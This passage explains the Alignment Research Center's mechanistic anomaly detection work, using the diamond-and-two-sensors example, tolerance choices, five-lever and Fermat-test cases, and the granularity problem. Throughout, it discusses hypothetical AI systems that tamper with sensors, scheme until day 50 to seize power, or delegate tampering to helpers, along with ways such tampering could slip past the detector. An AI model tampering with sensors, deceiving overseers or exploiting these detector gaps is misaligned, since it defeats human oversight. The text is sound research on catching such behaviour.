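With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation has to cover 99.9% of the behavior, so it can leave out the noise mechanism but not the diamond. An ordinary input, with a diamond in place, scores 1 because both of the allowed sub-explanations account for it. An input with both noises but no diamond scores 0 because the diamond-only sub-explanation fails to account for it, so the test flags the input. The test would still flag such inputs even if the agent set off the noises every day once the system was in use, because coverage is measured only on the trusted data.

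With ε = 0.0000001, the requirement rises to 99.99999%. The sub-explanation that uses only the diamond now falls just short, so the only plausibly good one is the full explanation, which also accounts for the tampering. The tampering therefore scores 1 and passes. Here, the very low tolerance makes the test treat the bad mechanism as a normal one.

The exact meaning of ε also matters near the boundary. The Alignment Research Center bounds the probability of the bad reasons, but its condition on sets concerns their share of the behavior. Here the noise mechanism has probability 0.0000005 but a share of 0.000001, because *A* happens only half the time. A tolerance of 0.0000007 would exceed the probability and still let the tampering through, so ε has to exceed the share to be safe.

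Mark Xu described a version of the test to Filan in 2023 that measures variance instead of probability. The mechanisms one keeps must explain, say, 99.9% of the variance in the model's behavior on the trusted data. During training, one could assume that the noises never occur together. With the rates used here, that assumption is wrong in 0.0000005 of cases, and the variance of *A* is about 0.25, so the assumption leaves about two millionths of the variance unexplained. But on an input where both noises occur without a diamond, it predicts that *A* is 0 when *A* is 1. Xu's reason for suspicion is that explaining this input requires a mechanism that could be dropped during training with almost no loss.

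Eric Neyman describes the test in terms of a model's internal features in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. In his version, we find the features that explain why the model does well on the trusted data, then use only those features to predict how well it will do on *x\**. Running the model would also give the right number, but it wouldn't show whether those features were the cause. In the sensor example, running the circuit returns *A* = 1 with or without tampering, while a prediction from the diamond feature alone is 1 for the ordinary case and 0 for the tampering.

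### Which behavior to explain

A mechanism can be too common to leave out of the explanation of one behavior yet contribute nothing to another. *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a variant of the glider example in which the second sensor often detects a live cell 100 steps after the first does. The Alignment Research Center supposes that gliders produce this pattern on 0.004% of time steps, coincidences on 0.0001%, and an "acorn", another arrangement of cells, on 0.000001%.

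If the behavior to explain is how often the pattern occurs, coincidences make up about 2.4% of it. With a tolerance of 0.001, the explanation would have to include them, so the test would treat a coincidence like a glider. If the behavior is instead the correlation between the sensors, coincidences don't count toward it, because unrelated sensors would produce them too. ARC then supposes that gliders explain 99.99% of this correlation and acorns the other 0.01%. An explanation without acorns still meets a requirement of 99.9%, so the test flags acorns.

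The diamond sensors behave similarly. If each noise occurred 10% of the time, both would occur without a diamond in 0.5% of cases, which is about 1% of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond. A tolerance of 0.001 would then be too small to drop the noise mechanism from an explanation of *A*, but the covariance between the sensors would still come entirely from the diamond.

Some cases depend on how often similar events occurred in the trusted data. A glider might start to fall apart after hitting one piece of debris, then recover by hitting another. ARC would probably count this as a glider only if such recoveries were too common in the trusted data for the test to drop them.

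### An explanation that holds without the diamond

Ramana Kumar raised a more basic objection in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post. He distinguished π, an explanation of how the model's circuits produce its predictions, from the ordinary explanation that the diamond is in the vault and the cameras work. Both fit the trusted data, but on a new input π might still fit when the ordinary explanation doesn't. The part of π that looks like object permanence might be a group of circuits that track real objects on the trusted data but not elsewhere. The model would then make its prediction for the "normal reason" even though the diamond was gone.

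Christiano replied that the test can still work if one explanation covers both the trusted data and the theft, as long as another covers the trusted data but not the theft. He was willing to assume that the model's concepts were arbitrarily strange and badly matched to human ones, but he doubted that Kumar's scenario could happen. He asked for a concrete example of what had happened in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and of a circuit that would naturally produce both the usual prediction and this one. He was less worried about a model that was wrong about what the camera would show, because people could train it on the new data.

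Suppose we change the sensor example so that the model contains a quantity *H*, "something that looks like a diamond is in view", which drives its predictions for both sensors. The link from *H* to the sensors explains everything on the trusted data, so the test can't drop it. A fake diamond also switches on *H*, so if π begins with *H*, the fake passes. If π goes back further, and the model computes *H* from separate representations of real and fake diamonds, a sub-explanation can drop the representation of fakes, and the fake fails the test. If the model uses the same computation for both, the explanation has no such part to drop. Christiano's reply therefore requires the model to process the theft differently and the explanation to go far enough back to include the difference.

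Filan raised a related difficulty with Xu. If a capable AI system wants the sensors to show a diamond, they probably will, so "the system wanted this" looks like one mechanism that sets off both sensors. Xu agreed that this was confusing and tentatively answered that mechanisms have to be more detailed, because wanting a result does not bring it about. The system's action still has to interfere with sensor 1 and with sensor 2, and one could assume that on the trusted data such interference never affects both at once.

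In comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vikrant Varma suggested two counterexamples. One was a variant of Kumar's, in which the robber exploits the model's alien notion of object permanence. Christiano responded by asking for the same details. The other was a deceptive model whose scheming produces its good behavior during training, so π would include the scheming. Christiano imagined such a model considering on each input whether to tell the truth or betray people, and always choosing the truth on the trusted data. A sub-explanation could replace that decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" and explain the trusted data equally well. This sub-explanation would not explain a lie, so the test would flag the lie.

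Xu gave Filan essentially the same answer about an AI system that checks the date every day and plans to seize power on day 50. If training covers only the first 40 days, any explanation of the system's good behavior has to include that the check always returns a day before 50, which is false on day 50. Both answers assume that the decision or the check is a distinct step in the computation that an explanation can hold constant.

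Kumar later argued that the approach was unfalsifiable, which he called a bold claim. He reasoned that a counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of safe-looking predictions still applies. No such case can exist if "knowing" this simply means that the usual explanation doesn't apply. In his reply under the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano argued that people can look for counterexamples without defining knowledge. They would need a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, yet no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the normal reason. He added that if researchers formalized explanations and learned to find them, they could test the method on actual cases of tampering.

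He conceded that nobody could settle the question confidently without a satisfactory definition of a heuristic argument. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he still believes that explanations will help people train models according to the causes of regularities. But he says ARC has not spent much time developing this idea recently, because the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all.

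### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Christiano himself worked out the most troubling version of this problem, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. His best example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To check a number *m*, the test raises a random smaller number *a* to the power *m* and divides the result by *m*. If the remainder is *a*, *m* passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of *a*. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560, one less than 561.

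Someone who defined "prime" as passing this test, and then searched for primes with an additional property, could end up with Carmichael numbers if the property was rare among primes. Similarly, someone who searched for plans that lead to smiling faces on camera could end up with a plan that involves tampering.

In this example, there are better tests, such as Rabin–Miller, which also uses smaller powers. Dividing 2^560 or 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2^140 by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the first remainder other than 1 would have to be 560. But people knew the Fermat test for many years before anyone found the better tests, and Christiano can imagine a training process that learns the equivalent of the Fermat test but never the equivalent of Rabin–Miller. The resulting model in some sense could not distinguish predicting real people from predicting tampering,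 but it could still help choose plans that disempower humanity.

He knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart. Even so, he put only about a 20% chance on the claim that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable having a formal version that is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The Alignment Research Center expects that mechanistic anomaly detection would not work if the claim fails. Any other approach to alignment would then probably have to rely on some further fact about tampering.

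### What the trusted data has to guarantee

The test needs an upper limit on how much of the behavior in the trusted data is due to bad reasons. Counting clean cases gives some evidence, as in Xu's example of a million samples, but people must be able to recognize tampering without the detector's help.

Even a perfect count would not be enough to choose ε, because π explains the model's predictions and not the events themselves. A model might attribute 1% of the diamonds it predicts on the trusted data to tampering, although none of those cases involved tampering. A tolerance of 0.001 would then be too small to drop tampering as a reason. ARC's assumption that the model predicts sensibly on this data makes such a large error less likely but doesn't provide a number. Raising ε to be safe may make the test drop rare but harmless reasons as well.

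Xu was unsure where clean data would come from when an AI system chooses its own actions. If the system is always trying to make it look as if there is a diamond, he asked in his interview with Filan, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" He suggested starting with a system whose settings are still random. Such a system can't act coherently enough to hack every sensor, so when the sensors show a diamond, there is one. People could then ask whether diamonds appear for the same reason under a more sophisticated system. Xu said he didn't quite know how this would work, and that people would still need a way to know that the trained system was not hacking the sensors.

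## New but harmless causes, 2022 to 2025: the usual reason for the reading, any reason for the fact

The test for tampering flags a prediction when an explanation can leave out the prediction's cause and still account for nearly everything in the trusted data. The test can also flag a clever new way of protecting the diamond. The Alignment Research Center considered this a much more serious problem than the rare false alarms it expected on familiar inputs, because a system allowed to do only what it has done before can't respond to new threats.

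Mark Xu illustrated the difficulty to Filan with the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI system to try something unprecedented to deflect it, but a badly motivated system might see that the meteor had distracted everyone and start a rebellion. Both responses are new, and Filan wasn't sure what notion of a mechanism would distinguish them.

### Three causal paths

Christiano sets out the problem in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post of November 2022. The diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera, and there are three ways for both sensors to show it undisturbed:

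1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it stays where it is.
2. Someone tries to steal it, but a clever defense stops them, so it stays where it is.
3. A robber steals it and tampers with the camera and the plate.

If the trusted data contains no attempted thefts, the first path accounts for almost everything the model predicts there. The model may represent the other two paths, but it gives them very little probability, so an explanation can leave out the clever defense as easily as the tampering.

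The running example needs one more event to show this. In it, two sensors watch a diamond that is present half the time, and noise sets off each sensor once in a thousand cases. Let *D*, which says whether the diamond is present, now have two possible causes:

- *U*: the diamond is in the vault and nobody tries to take it.
- *W*: a robber comes for the diamond, but a wall stops him.

*U* and *W* never happen together, so *D* = *U* + *W*. Suppose the model gives *W* a probability of 0.0000005 on the trusted data and *U* the rest of *D*'s 0.5. The probability that both noises occur without a diamond is also 0.0000005. The wall and the double noise then each account for about one millionth of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond. With a tolerance of 0.001, a sub-explanation may drop either of them, so the test gives a score of 0 to both an input with a wall and one with tampering.

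David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives a more extreme example in his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm to shoot down the robber's nanobots, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. If nanobots never appeared in the trusted data, is the diamond still there for the usual reason? Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could put this defense on the normal side and tampering on the other.

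By Matolcsi's account, his colleagues agreed that a detector with only a set of examples would probably flag the nanobots. They disagreed about how strange a harmless event had to be to set off a false alarm. He expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a somewhat different drill, while others expected them only in more outlandish cases. He also doubted that the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. In a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms among the objections he found most serious, but added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

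ARC had reasons to continue even without a solution. A system that had to keep the diamond on camera in the usual way might still do so through plans that no person could understand. And for some purposes, such as catching a model that behaves well only until it can get away with betrayal, it might be enough to flag everything new and have people examine it. Xu described to Filan a process in which people would keep a list of accepted mechanisms, inspect anything outside it, and add whatever turned out to be harmless. This works if the world changes slowly and people can judge what they are looking at. If a meteor were approaching, for example, there might not be enough time for inspection, and people may not understand the best defense.

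### Choosing what to explain

One reply is that the detector doesn't have to explain everything the AI system does. In his interview with Filan, Xu divided the system into three parts. A policy chooses an action, a predictor works out what the cameras would show afterward, and an image classifier checks the predicted pictures for a diamond. He first proposed explaining all three together.

Filan then imagined that the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI system beats him at chess. A system that had never thought about chess would have to start, which looks like a new mechanism in the policy. Xu answered that the detector could take the action as given and explain only the predictor and the classifier. It would then check whether the action leads to a diamond on camera for a normal reason, however the policy came up with it.

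This requires a model in which planning and prediction are separate. Filan pointed out that developers would have to build the model that way or find the division inside a network they had trained as a whole. Finding it sounds much like the original problem of finding mechanisms. Xu thought an outside evaluator might work instead, if it was as good as the policy at judging actions. But he couldn't say how anyone would know it was that good without already solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and he did not find the idea particularly plausible.

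Separating the parts would also leave a more basic problem, because the predictor has to represent the chess game to predict that the diamond will survive. If walls protected the diamond in training and a chess victory protects it now, the causes differ even inside the predictor. Xu agreed that this was probably a new mechanism.

He proposes requiring the normal reason for the camera reading but not for the diamond's presence. The diamond should appear on camera because it is there and the camera works, but it can be there for any reason, whether a wall, a chess victory or a nanobot swarm. The same applies to the people the diamond stands for. They should look healthy because they are healthy, even if they are healthy because of a new kind of meteor shield.

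A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post raised the case of a safe cure for cancer. No trusted data could show a cure working for the normal reason, because no such cure exists yet. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but doesn't have to *remain healthy* for the normal reason. The commenter suspected that this approach might still fail for something like a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around a star, where there may be no familiar fact like health to look for.

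### Why the sensors agree

Drawing this distinction requires identifying where "the diamond is there" falls in the chain of causes. Christiano thought this was impossible with only one sensor. If a wall keeps the diamond in place and the camera then shows it, the camera's reading doesn't determine whether the "normal reason" should start at the wall, the diamond or the light entering the lens.

A second sensor helps because both readings depend on the diamond. The Alignment Research Center proposes to find the fact by tracing the readings back to their nearest common cause. If nobody attempts a theft, or if a defense succeeds, that cause is the safe diamond. If a robber tampers with both sensors, neither reading is caused by a safe diamond.

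As Xu noted to Filan, both sensors report a diamond far more often than they would if they were unrelated. He would like to ask whether they are correlated for the normal reason, but a correlation describes many cases and a detector has to judge one. He therefore asks about *A*, the statement that both sensors report a diamond. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of *A* on the trusted data.
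2. Keep only those that also account for sensor 1's reading on the new input and, separately, for sensor 2's reading.
3. From these, choose the one that accounts for as little of *A* as possible on the new input.
4. If even this one accounts for *A*, accept the input. Otherwise, flag it.

The earlier test lacked the second step, which makes the sub-explanation include whatever caused the readings this time, even if that cause is new. The third step then checks whether that cause leads to the sensors' agreement by a route that is also needed to explain the trusted data.

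### The wall passes, and double tampering fails

The running example is small enough to work this out exactly. Since every quantity is 0 or 1, the two sensors and their agreement can be written as

*S*₁ = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *N*₁

*S*₂ = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *N*₂

*A* = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *N*₁ × *N*₂

The third line is the product of the first two. Its first term covers the cases with a diamond, and its second covers the cases with double noise and no diamond. As before, with a tolerance of 0.001, every sub-explanation must keep the first term but may drop the second.

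Suppose a robber comes and the wall stops him, so *W* is 1 and *U* and both noises are 0. The earlier test allowed a sub-explanation to drop *W*, but dropping it here makes *D* equal to 0 and leaves both sensors off, which fails the second step of the procedure. Keeping *W* makes *D* equal to 1, and the term that every sub-explanation must keep then makes *A* equal to 1. Even the least favorable sub-explanation accounts for the agreement, so the wall passes.

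If the robber takes the diamond and an agent sets off both noises, *U*, *W* and *D* are 0, while *N*₁ and *N*₂ are 1. A sub-explanation has to keep both noises to account for the separate readings, but it can drop their joint term from *A*. That leaves *A* = *D* = 0, so the test flags the tampering.

Christiano describes the same result as a set of links between events. The chosen sub-explanation keeps the links from "no stealing" and "clever defense" to "diamond safe", and from "diamond safe" to each sensor and to the covariance between the sensors. It also keeps the links from "robber tampers" to each sensor, but drops the link from "robber tampers" to the covariance. Tampering can therefore have a single cause, such as a robber with a plan, and still fail the test.

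The wall's success depends on how the explanation divides up the agreement. Since *D* = *U* + *W*, one could also write

*A* = *U* + *W* + (1 − *D*) × *N*₁ × *N*₂

This is the same function, but if its three terms count as separate mechanisms, a sub-explanation can keep *W* in the formulas for the two sensors and drop it from the formula for *A*. Doing so loses only about one millionth of *A* on the trusted data, but it makes the wall fail exactly as tampering does. The method therefore needs an explanation in which the agreement depends on the diamond's presence as a whole, however the diamond got there.

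The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recognized that the method's success would depend on the details of how explanations and attributions work. The method looked plausible for simple explanations, such as those used in cumulant propagation, but ARC mostly set it aside until it knew more.

### Five levers

Xu gave Filan a version in which tampering is also the cheaper choice. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. The predictor receives the positions of five levers, all initially off. Flipping levers 1, 2 and 3 builds a wall that stops the robber. Lever 4 turns on sensor 1, and lever 5 turns on sensor 2. Each lever costs a dollar to flip.

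Someone who searches for the easiest way to turn on both sensors will find levers 4 and 5. To avoid this, they should look for an action that turns on each sensor for any reason, but in a way that forces the conclusion that both are on.

| Levers on | Cost | Diamond | Sensors | Must every allowed sub-explanation conclude that both sensors are on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Gone | Both off | No |
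| 4 and 5 | $2 | Gone | Both on | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | In place | Both on | Yes |
| All five | $5 | In place | Both on | No |

For levers 4 and 5, a sub-explanation can leave out the joint effect, since explaining the trusted data didn't require it. For levers 1, 2 and 3, a sub-explanation has to include the wall to account for either sensor, and together with the trusted data, this implies that a diamond sets off both sensors.

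Xu said it wouldn't really matter if the action also flipped levers 4 and 5, since the wall would still protect the diamond. The procedure above would flag that action anyway, because a sub-explanation could drop the wall and attribute each reading to its own lever, leaving the agreement between the readings unexplained. The mistake is harmless here because other safe settings still pass. If a partly built wall does nothing, 11 of the 32 possible settings turn on both sensors. Only three of these pass, and all three keep the diamond safe. The one that flips the fewest levers just builds the wall.

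### Both sensors on, but not both

The test catches tampering by using a sub-explanation in which sensor 1 is on, sensor 2 is on, and the statement "both sensors are on" is false. Xu admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd. No true probability distribution permits this combination, which was one of Xu's reasons for rejecting maximum entropy.

If one insisted on a consistent distribution anyway, every sub-explanation would have to account for *A*, because the procedure requires it to account for both readings. Every input on which both sensors reported a diamond would then score 1, including every case of tampering, so the test would never flag anything.

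The estimator therefore has to be able to accept both readings without drawing the obvious conclusion. But if it could always refuse to draw such conclusions, the wall would fail too. Xu answers that the trusted data determines which conclusions the estimator must draw. Accounting for 99.9% of what happened in that data requires "a diamond sets off both sensors" but not "both noises can happen together".

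### Better sensors

A harmless action can also change the sensors themselves. Filan imagined two people who act as sensors by watching camera feeds and reporting whether everyone is well. An AI system might keep them from getting sick, help them concentrate, or encourage them to talk to each other. Their reports would become more accurate and perhaps more closely correlated, for reasons that were absent in training. Almost anything useful the system did might have some effect like this.

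Xu was unsure whether the test would flag such improvements. As a starting point, he suggested leaving them to people while the AI system protected everyone from outside threats. If people added a sixth camera to five existing ones, the system would ignore it by default, because its concept of a safe diamond would involve only the first five. People would then have to collect new trusted data with all six. They could check the new data with the old cameras, as long as they didn't replace every camera at once.

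### Tampering done halfway

Matolcsi describes a later form of the idea, which he calls the fragility of sensor tampering. He thinks the two-sensor method was its precursor. He wrote his account after leaving ARC and says he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that Matolcsi's posts leave out much of what ARC now considers central.

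Matolcsi imagines asking a powerful predictor what would happen if the AI system carried out only some of its proposed actions. If the system is honestly defending the diamond but doesn't lock the door, the robber may get away with the diamond, and all the cameras then show the same empty vault. If the system is tampering but leaves one camera alone, that camera shows an empty vault while the others still show a diamond. If any subset of the actions leads to conflicting camera images, the plan involves tampering.

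Xu's levers behave this way. There are eight ways to carry out all, some or none of the plan to flip levers 1, 2 and 3, and the sensors agree in all eight. For the plan to flip levers 4 and 5, there are four ways, and the sensors disagree in two. This version also avoids the impossible combination of readings, because every subset is an action someone could take.

Matolcsi thinks this is clever but doesn't see why it needs heuristic explanations. Researchers could instead delete parts of an input, or add noise to a model's internal activity, and look for signs of tampering. He considers this approach, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", very promising. As he understands it, ARC hopes an explanation would offer a more principled way to delete parts of the reasons why an action works. As far as he knew, nobody had developed this into a concrete proposal.

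He also mentions that the number of subsets grows exponentially, so a plan with 30 steps has more than a billion. This worries him less, since an efficient search could probably find a revealing subset without trying them all.

Delegation is harder to handle. An AI system could hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. If it skips half the steps of hiring them, they may not do the job at all, and the cameras will again agree. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC's reply is to delete parts of the explanation, not parts of the action. The explanation would cover the helpers' tampering with each camera separately, and dropping the part about one camera would leave an incoherent account.

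But a shorter explanation is that the people do what they were hired to do. It explains both cameras at once and has no part that can be dropped partway through. Matolcsi warns in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that such explanations are dangerous, because someone who knows only that the helpers pursue a goal can't tell whether they achieve it by legitimate means. Xu had told Filan that wanting a result isn't a detailed enough mechanism, but a method for finding explanations would still have to produce the details.

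ARC doesn't claim to solve every problem of this kind. A 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, evidently by Christiano, agrees with the warning and says that an AI system would be unsure whether a system it built was aligned. ARC thinks that even an aligned AI system might fail to align its successors, and would try to give it good techniques for doing so, as it does for human researchers. Earlier, in ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano argued that delegation alone is a poor reason to abandon an approach, since separate tactics can often deal with it, such as supervising an AI system closely for signs that it is creating other agents. He accepted that researchers would have to face these cases eventually.

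Matolcsi never managed to understand what deleting part of an explanation would mean in general. An honest defense of the diamond relies on facts like "gravity is constant". He says he has no idea whether the cameras would contradict each other if that fact were deleted, and allows that he may have misunderstood the proposal. The 2022 method gives a partial answer. Gravity holds the diamond on its pedestal in every trusted case, so an explanation without it would account for too little of the trusted data. When gravity returns the diamond to its place after the nanobot battle, the explanation must again include gravity to account for either sensor. But this answer depends on how the explanation is divided into parts, which ARC hasn't specified.

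The last objection is that the test can flag a completely honest plan. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and hide the theft by altering every camera, and the AI system protects the diamond and all the cameras. If one deletes its defense of the diamond and of half the cameras, the robber takes the diamond, the altered cameras still show it, and the protected ones show an empty vault. The test flags the plan because the cameras disagree. The two-sensor method appears to have the same weakness. If its mechanisms include the defense of each sensor, a sub-explanation can drop all the defenses and attribute both readings to the robber without explaining why they agree. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution.

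## The granularity problem, 2023 to 2025: which mechanisms count as different?

Every version of the test so far begins with an explanation that someone has already divided into mechanisms. In the diamond example, the division looks obvious because the formula for *A*, the statement that both sensors report a diamond, has one term for the diamond and another for the double noise. A trained network doesn't come with such a formula. Mark Xu told Filan that there would probably be "no such thing as one mechanism as distinct from other mechanisms". He expected a "layered mess", in which one thing splits into two and these interact with a third, so that nobody could look at a program and count seven separate mechanisms in it. He still described a heuristic argument as a set of mechanisms and the relations between them, but he wasn't satisfied with that wording.

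### How the division changes the result

In the simplest setting, the reasons are disjoint and their probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ add up to *P*. A sub-explanation that leaves out only reason *k* then covers *P* − *p*ₖ. It is plausibly good if this is at least (1 − ε)*P*, or equivalently if *p*ₖ is at most ε*P*. The test therefore flags a new input due to reason *k* alone whenever reason *k* accounts for at most a fraction ε of the behavior on the trusted data. If the fraction is larger, every allowed sub-explanation must include reason *k*, and the input passes.

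In the running example, the diamond contributes 0.5 and the double noise 0.0000005, so *P* is 0.5000005. With ε = 0.001, a sub-explanation can drop any reason with a probability of up to 0.0005000005. Now suppose we sort the diamond cases by the direction the diamond is facing, without changing the vault or the sensors. If there are 10 equally common directions, each has a probability of 0.05, which is far too high to drop. If there are 1,000, each has a probability of 0.0005, which is just low enough. For any real diamond, some allowed sub-explanation then leaves out the direction it is facing, so the test flags every normal input, whereas with 999 directions it would flag none.

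| How we divide the causes of *A* | Share of each normal cause | Real diamond, ε = 0.001 | Double noise, no diamond, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something makes the sensors look good" | 100% | Passes | Passes |
| Diamond; double noise | 99.9999% | Passes | Flagged |
| 10 directions; double noise | About 10% | Passes | Flagged |
| 1,000 directions; double noise | Just under 0.1% | Flagged | Flagged |

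Each sub-explanation in the last row misses only about 0.1% of the trusted cases, yet the test flags every trusted case because it applies the least favorable sub-explanation to each input. The total share of false alarms can therefore be far larger than ε. For example, if ten common directions make up 99% of the cases and 100 rare ones split the other 1% equally, each rare direction accounts for only 0.01%, but the test flags 1% of normal inputs.

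Splitting causes this problem only when different inputs depend on different parts. In a messy model, a thousand heuristics might each contribute 0.1% to every prediction. Leaving one out then removes 0.1% of each prediction, so every normal input still scores 0.999.

In the Alignment Research Center's November 2022 post, Christiano described an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important factors produce the behavior, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence. If a diamond appears safe on a new input because of kind number 79,927,168, the test can't distinguish this from tampering. He considered such false alarms mild and manageable, and suggested two remedies.

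One option is to make ε smaller. This works only if tampering is rarer than the rarest normal cause, since ε has to lie between their shares. With 1,000 directions, any ε from 0.000001 up to just under 0.001 gives the right results. With a million directions, each direction is exactly as likely as the double noise, so no ε can separate them. A smaller ε also requires cleaner trusted data.

The other remedy is to ask the AI system for a distribution of plans that more closely matches the normal distribution of reasons. This seems to mean judging many plans together. If 1,000 plans each rely on a different direction, a sub-explanation that lacks one direction still accounts for 99.9% of them. If every plan in a batch relies on the double noise, a sub-explanation without it accounts for none of them. But a batch of 999 honest plans and one case of tampering would also score 99.9%, so this remedy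 can limit the share of tampering but not rule it out.

### Merging too much

The first row of the table shows the opposite error. If the explanation is just that something makes the sensors look good, this single mechanism accounts for all of *A* on the trusted data, so no sub-explanation can drop it. It accounts for tampering just as well, so tampering passes.

A coarse explanation can still be good. Filan gave the example of a ball that starts at rest at the top of a frictionless ramp. If the ramp is 5 meters high, the ball reaches the bottom at about 10 meters per second, because its loss of height becomes speed. This explanation holds whether the ramp is straight or sends the ball through several loops. It doesn't apply if someone puts the ball at the bottom and pushes it to the same speed.

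An explanation in terms of energy thus treats all the possible paths as one reason but excludes the push. A detector needs an explanation of the diamond that likewise treats all 1,000 directions as one reason and a fake diamond as another. Physicists already know which quantity to track for the ball, but researchers still have to find the equivalent for the network.

### Terms in a sum

Christiano recognized that the test depends heavily on which sub-explanations it allows. In the Alignment Research Center's post, he says choosing a sub-explanation should be more like picking terms from a sum than training a classifier that can label any case good or bad.

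In the diamond example, both sensors report a diamond in five possible situations:

- The diamond is present without noise: 0.4990005
- The diamond is present with noise in sensor 1 only: 0.0004995
- The diamond is present with noise in sensor 2 only: 0.0004995
- The diamond is present with both noises: 0.0000005
- The diamond is absent with both noises: 0.0000005

The formula for *A* has two terms, so there are four ways to keep or drop them. A classifier that can accept or reject each situation separately has 32 options. With ε = 0.001, it can reject any one of the last four situations. The test would then flag a real diamond whenever noise had affected either sensor, which happens in about 0.2% of the cases with a diamond. If the classifier could also use the time or the exact pixels, hardly any two inputs would be alike, as if the diamond had an unlimited number of directions, and the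 test would flag every input.

Terms in a sum are less flexible because they apply to every input. Dropping the diamond term removes nearly all the trusted cases, so nobody can drop it just to exclude one new diamond. But Christiano's condition doesn't determine which sum to use. The 1,000 directions are also terms in a sum, since *D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*₁₀₀₀.

In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggested scoring an explanation by how much it explains minus its length. This score could help here, because listing 1,000 directions makes the explanation longer without making the sensors' agreement less surprising, so an explanation with a single diamond term scores higher. The score helps less if the model really uses a billion separate heuristics, because a complete explanation may then have to mention them all.

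### Taking the parts from the model

Two outputs could also be said to have the same reason if they use the same parts of the network. Christiano wants explanations to make finer distinctions than this. In the Alignment Research Center's example of a deceptive model, honest and dishonest outputs involve the same parts of the network, but he still wants the explanation to distinguish them.

The parts of an explanation may also differ from the parts of the model. A 2025 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discussed this problem for transcoders, which are simpler components trained to stand in for parts of a network. A transcoder can produce the same results as the part it replaces by a different mechanism, and the two mechanisms may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

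The Transformer Circuits Thread article adds that a transcoder's mechanism can diverge only so far from the network's, because each transcoder has to reproduce the network's internal state after a single step. Two sorting programs that had the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Even so, one can construct cases where a transcoder uses a different mechanism. For a detector, this could mean that the explanation drops a part the model never had, or lacks one that matters on a new input.

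### Conditions that never varied

Xu answered the example of the system that plans to seize power on day 50 by telling Filan that the detector might flag any condition that was constant in training but later changed. It might do this without having to predict what the system would do next.

He saw that this would flag too much. If a system is trained only on dates before 2024, the condition "the year is before 2024" is also always true during training, and it becomes false on January 1, 2024. Filan mentioned Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its users insisted that the year was 2023, which no user had done in training, and the disagreement affected much else in its conversations.

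Let *c* be a condition that equals 1 throughout the trusted data, and let the model's output be *g*(*x*, *c*). A sub-explanation that fixes *c* at 1 explains all of the model's behavior on that data, however small ε is. On a new input where *c* is 0, it still gives the right output if *g*(*x*, 0) = *g*(*x*, 1). A test that compares only outputs would therefore not flag a new year if the model didn't use the date, but it would flag an answer if the model used the year to work out someone's age. The check for day 50 has the same form, so we can't tell whether a change in a condition is dangerous just from knowing that the condition was constant in the trusted data.

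Xu didn't want to flag a model that adds numbers larger than any it has seen, as long as it uses the algorithm it learned. The numbers added in the trusted data may all have been below 1,000, but the usual method of adding columns and carrying digits doesn't depend on that, so an explanation based on this method also covers larger numbers.

This result also depends on the level of description. Suppose a network has a separate group of neurons for each column, and the group for thousands always output 0 in training but outputs 4 when the model adds 1,200 and 3,500. If we describe individual neurons, a value that was constant in training has changed, so the test flags the sum. If we describe the algorithm, as Xu's verdict requires, the model has carried out a familiar step in one more column.

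He gave Filan an argument for preferring such descriptions, though he called it handwavy. Almost every input is new in some way, so a model that handles them well must be using forms of reasoning that work across many cases, and he hopes that mechanisms will correspond to these. For example, an AI journalist may never have seen anything like the brief revolt in Russia in 2023. The detector shouldn't flag it for looking at its camera images and describing them as usual, but should flag it if it starts making things up or hides the revolt out of loyalty to Russia.

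Filan was skeptical and changed the example to an AI system in charge of the Russian military. If part of its army rebelled, the system would have to think about a problem it had never considered. Someone learning chess likewise has to think about new things, such as tempo and position. One can still say that both reason in the same way as before, but only at a very general level. At that level, Filan argued, a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing when it takes over.

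### A list of known mechanisms

Xu thinks this matters less if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. His process of listing accepted mechanisms and inspecting anything else should catch a system that betrays people on as few as one input in a billion, and people could retrain the system to avoid any harmful mechanism they found.

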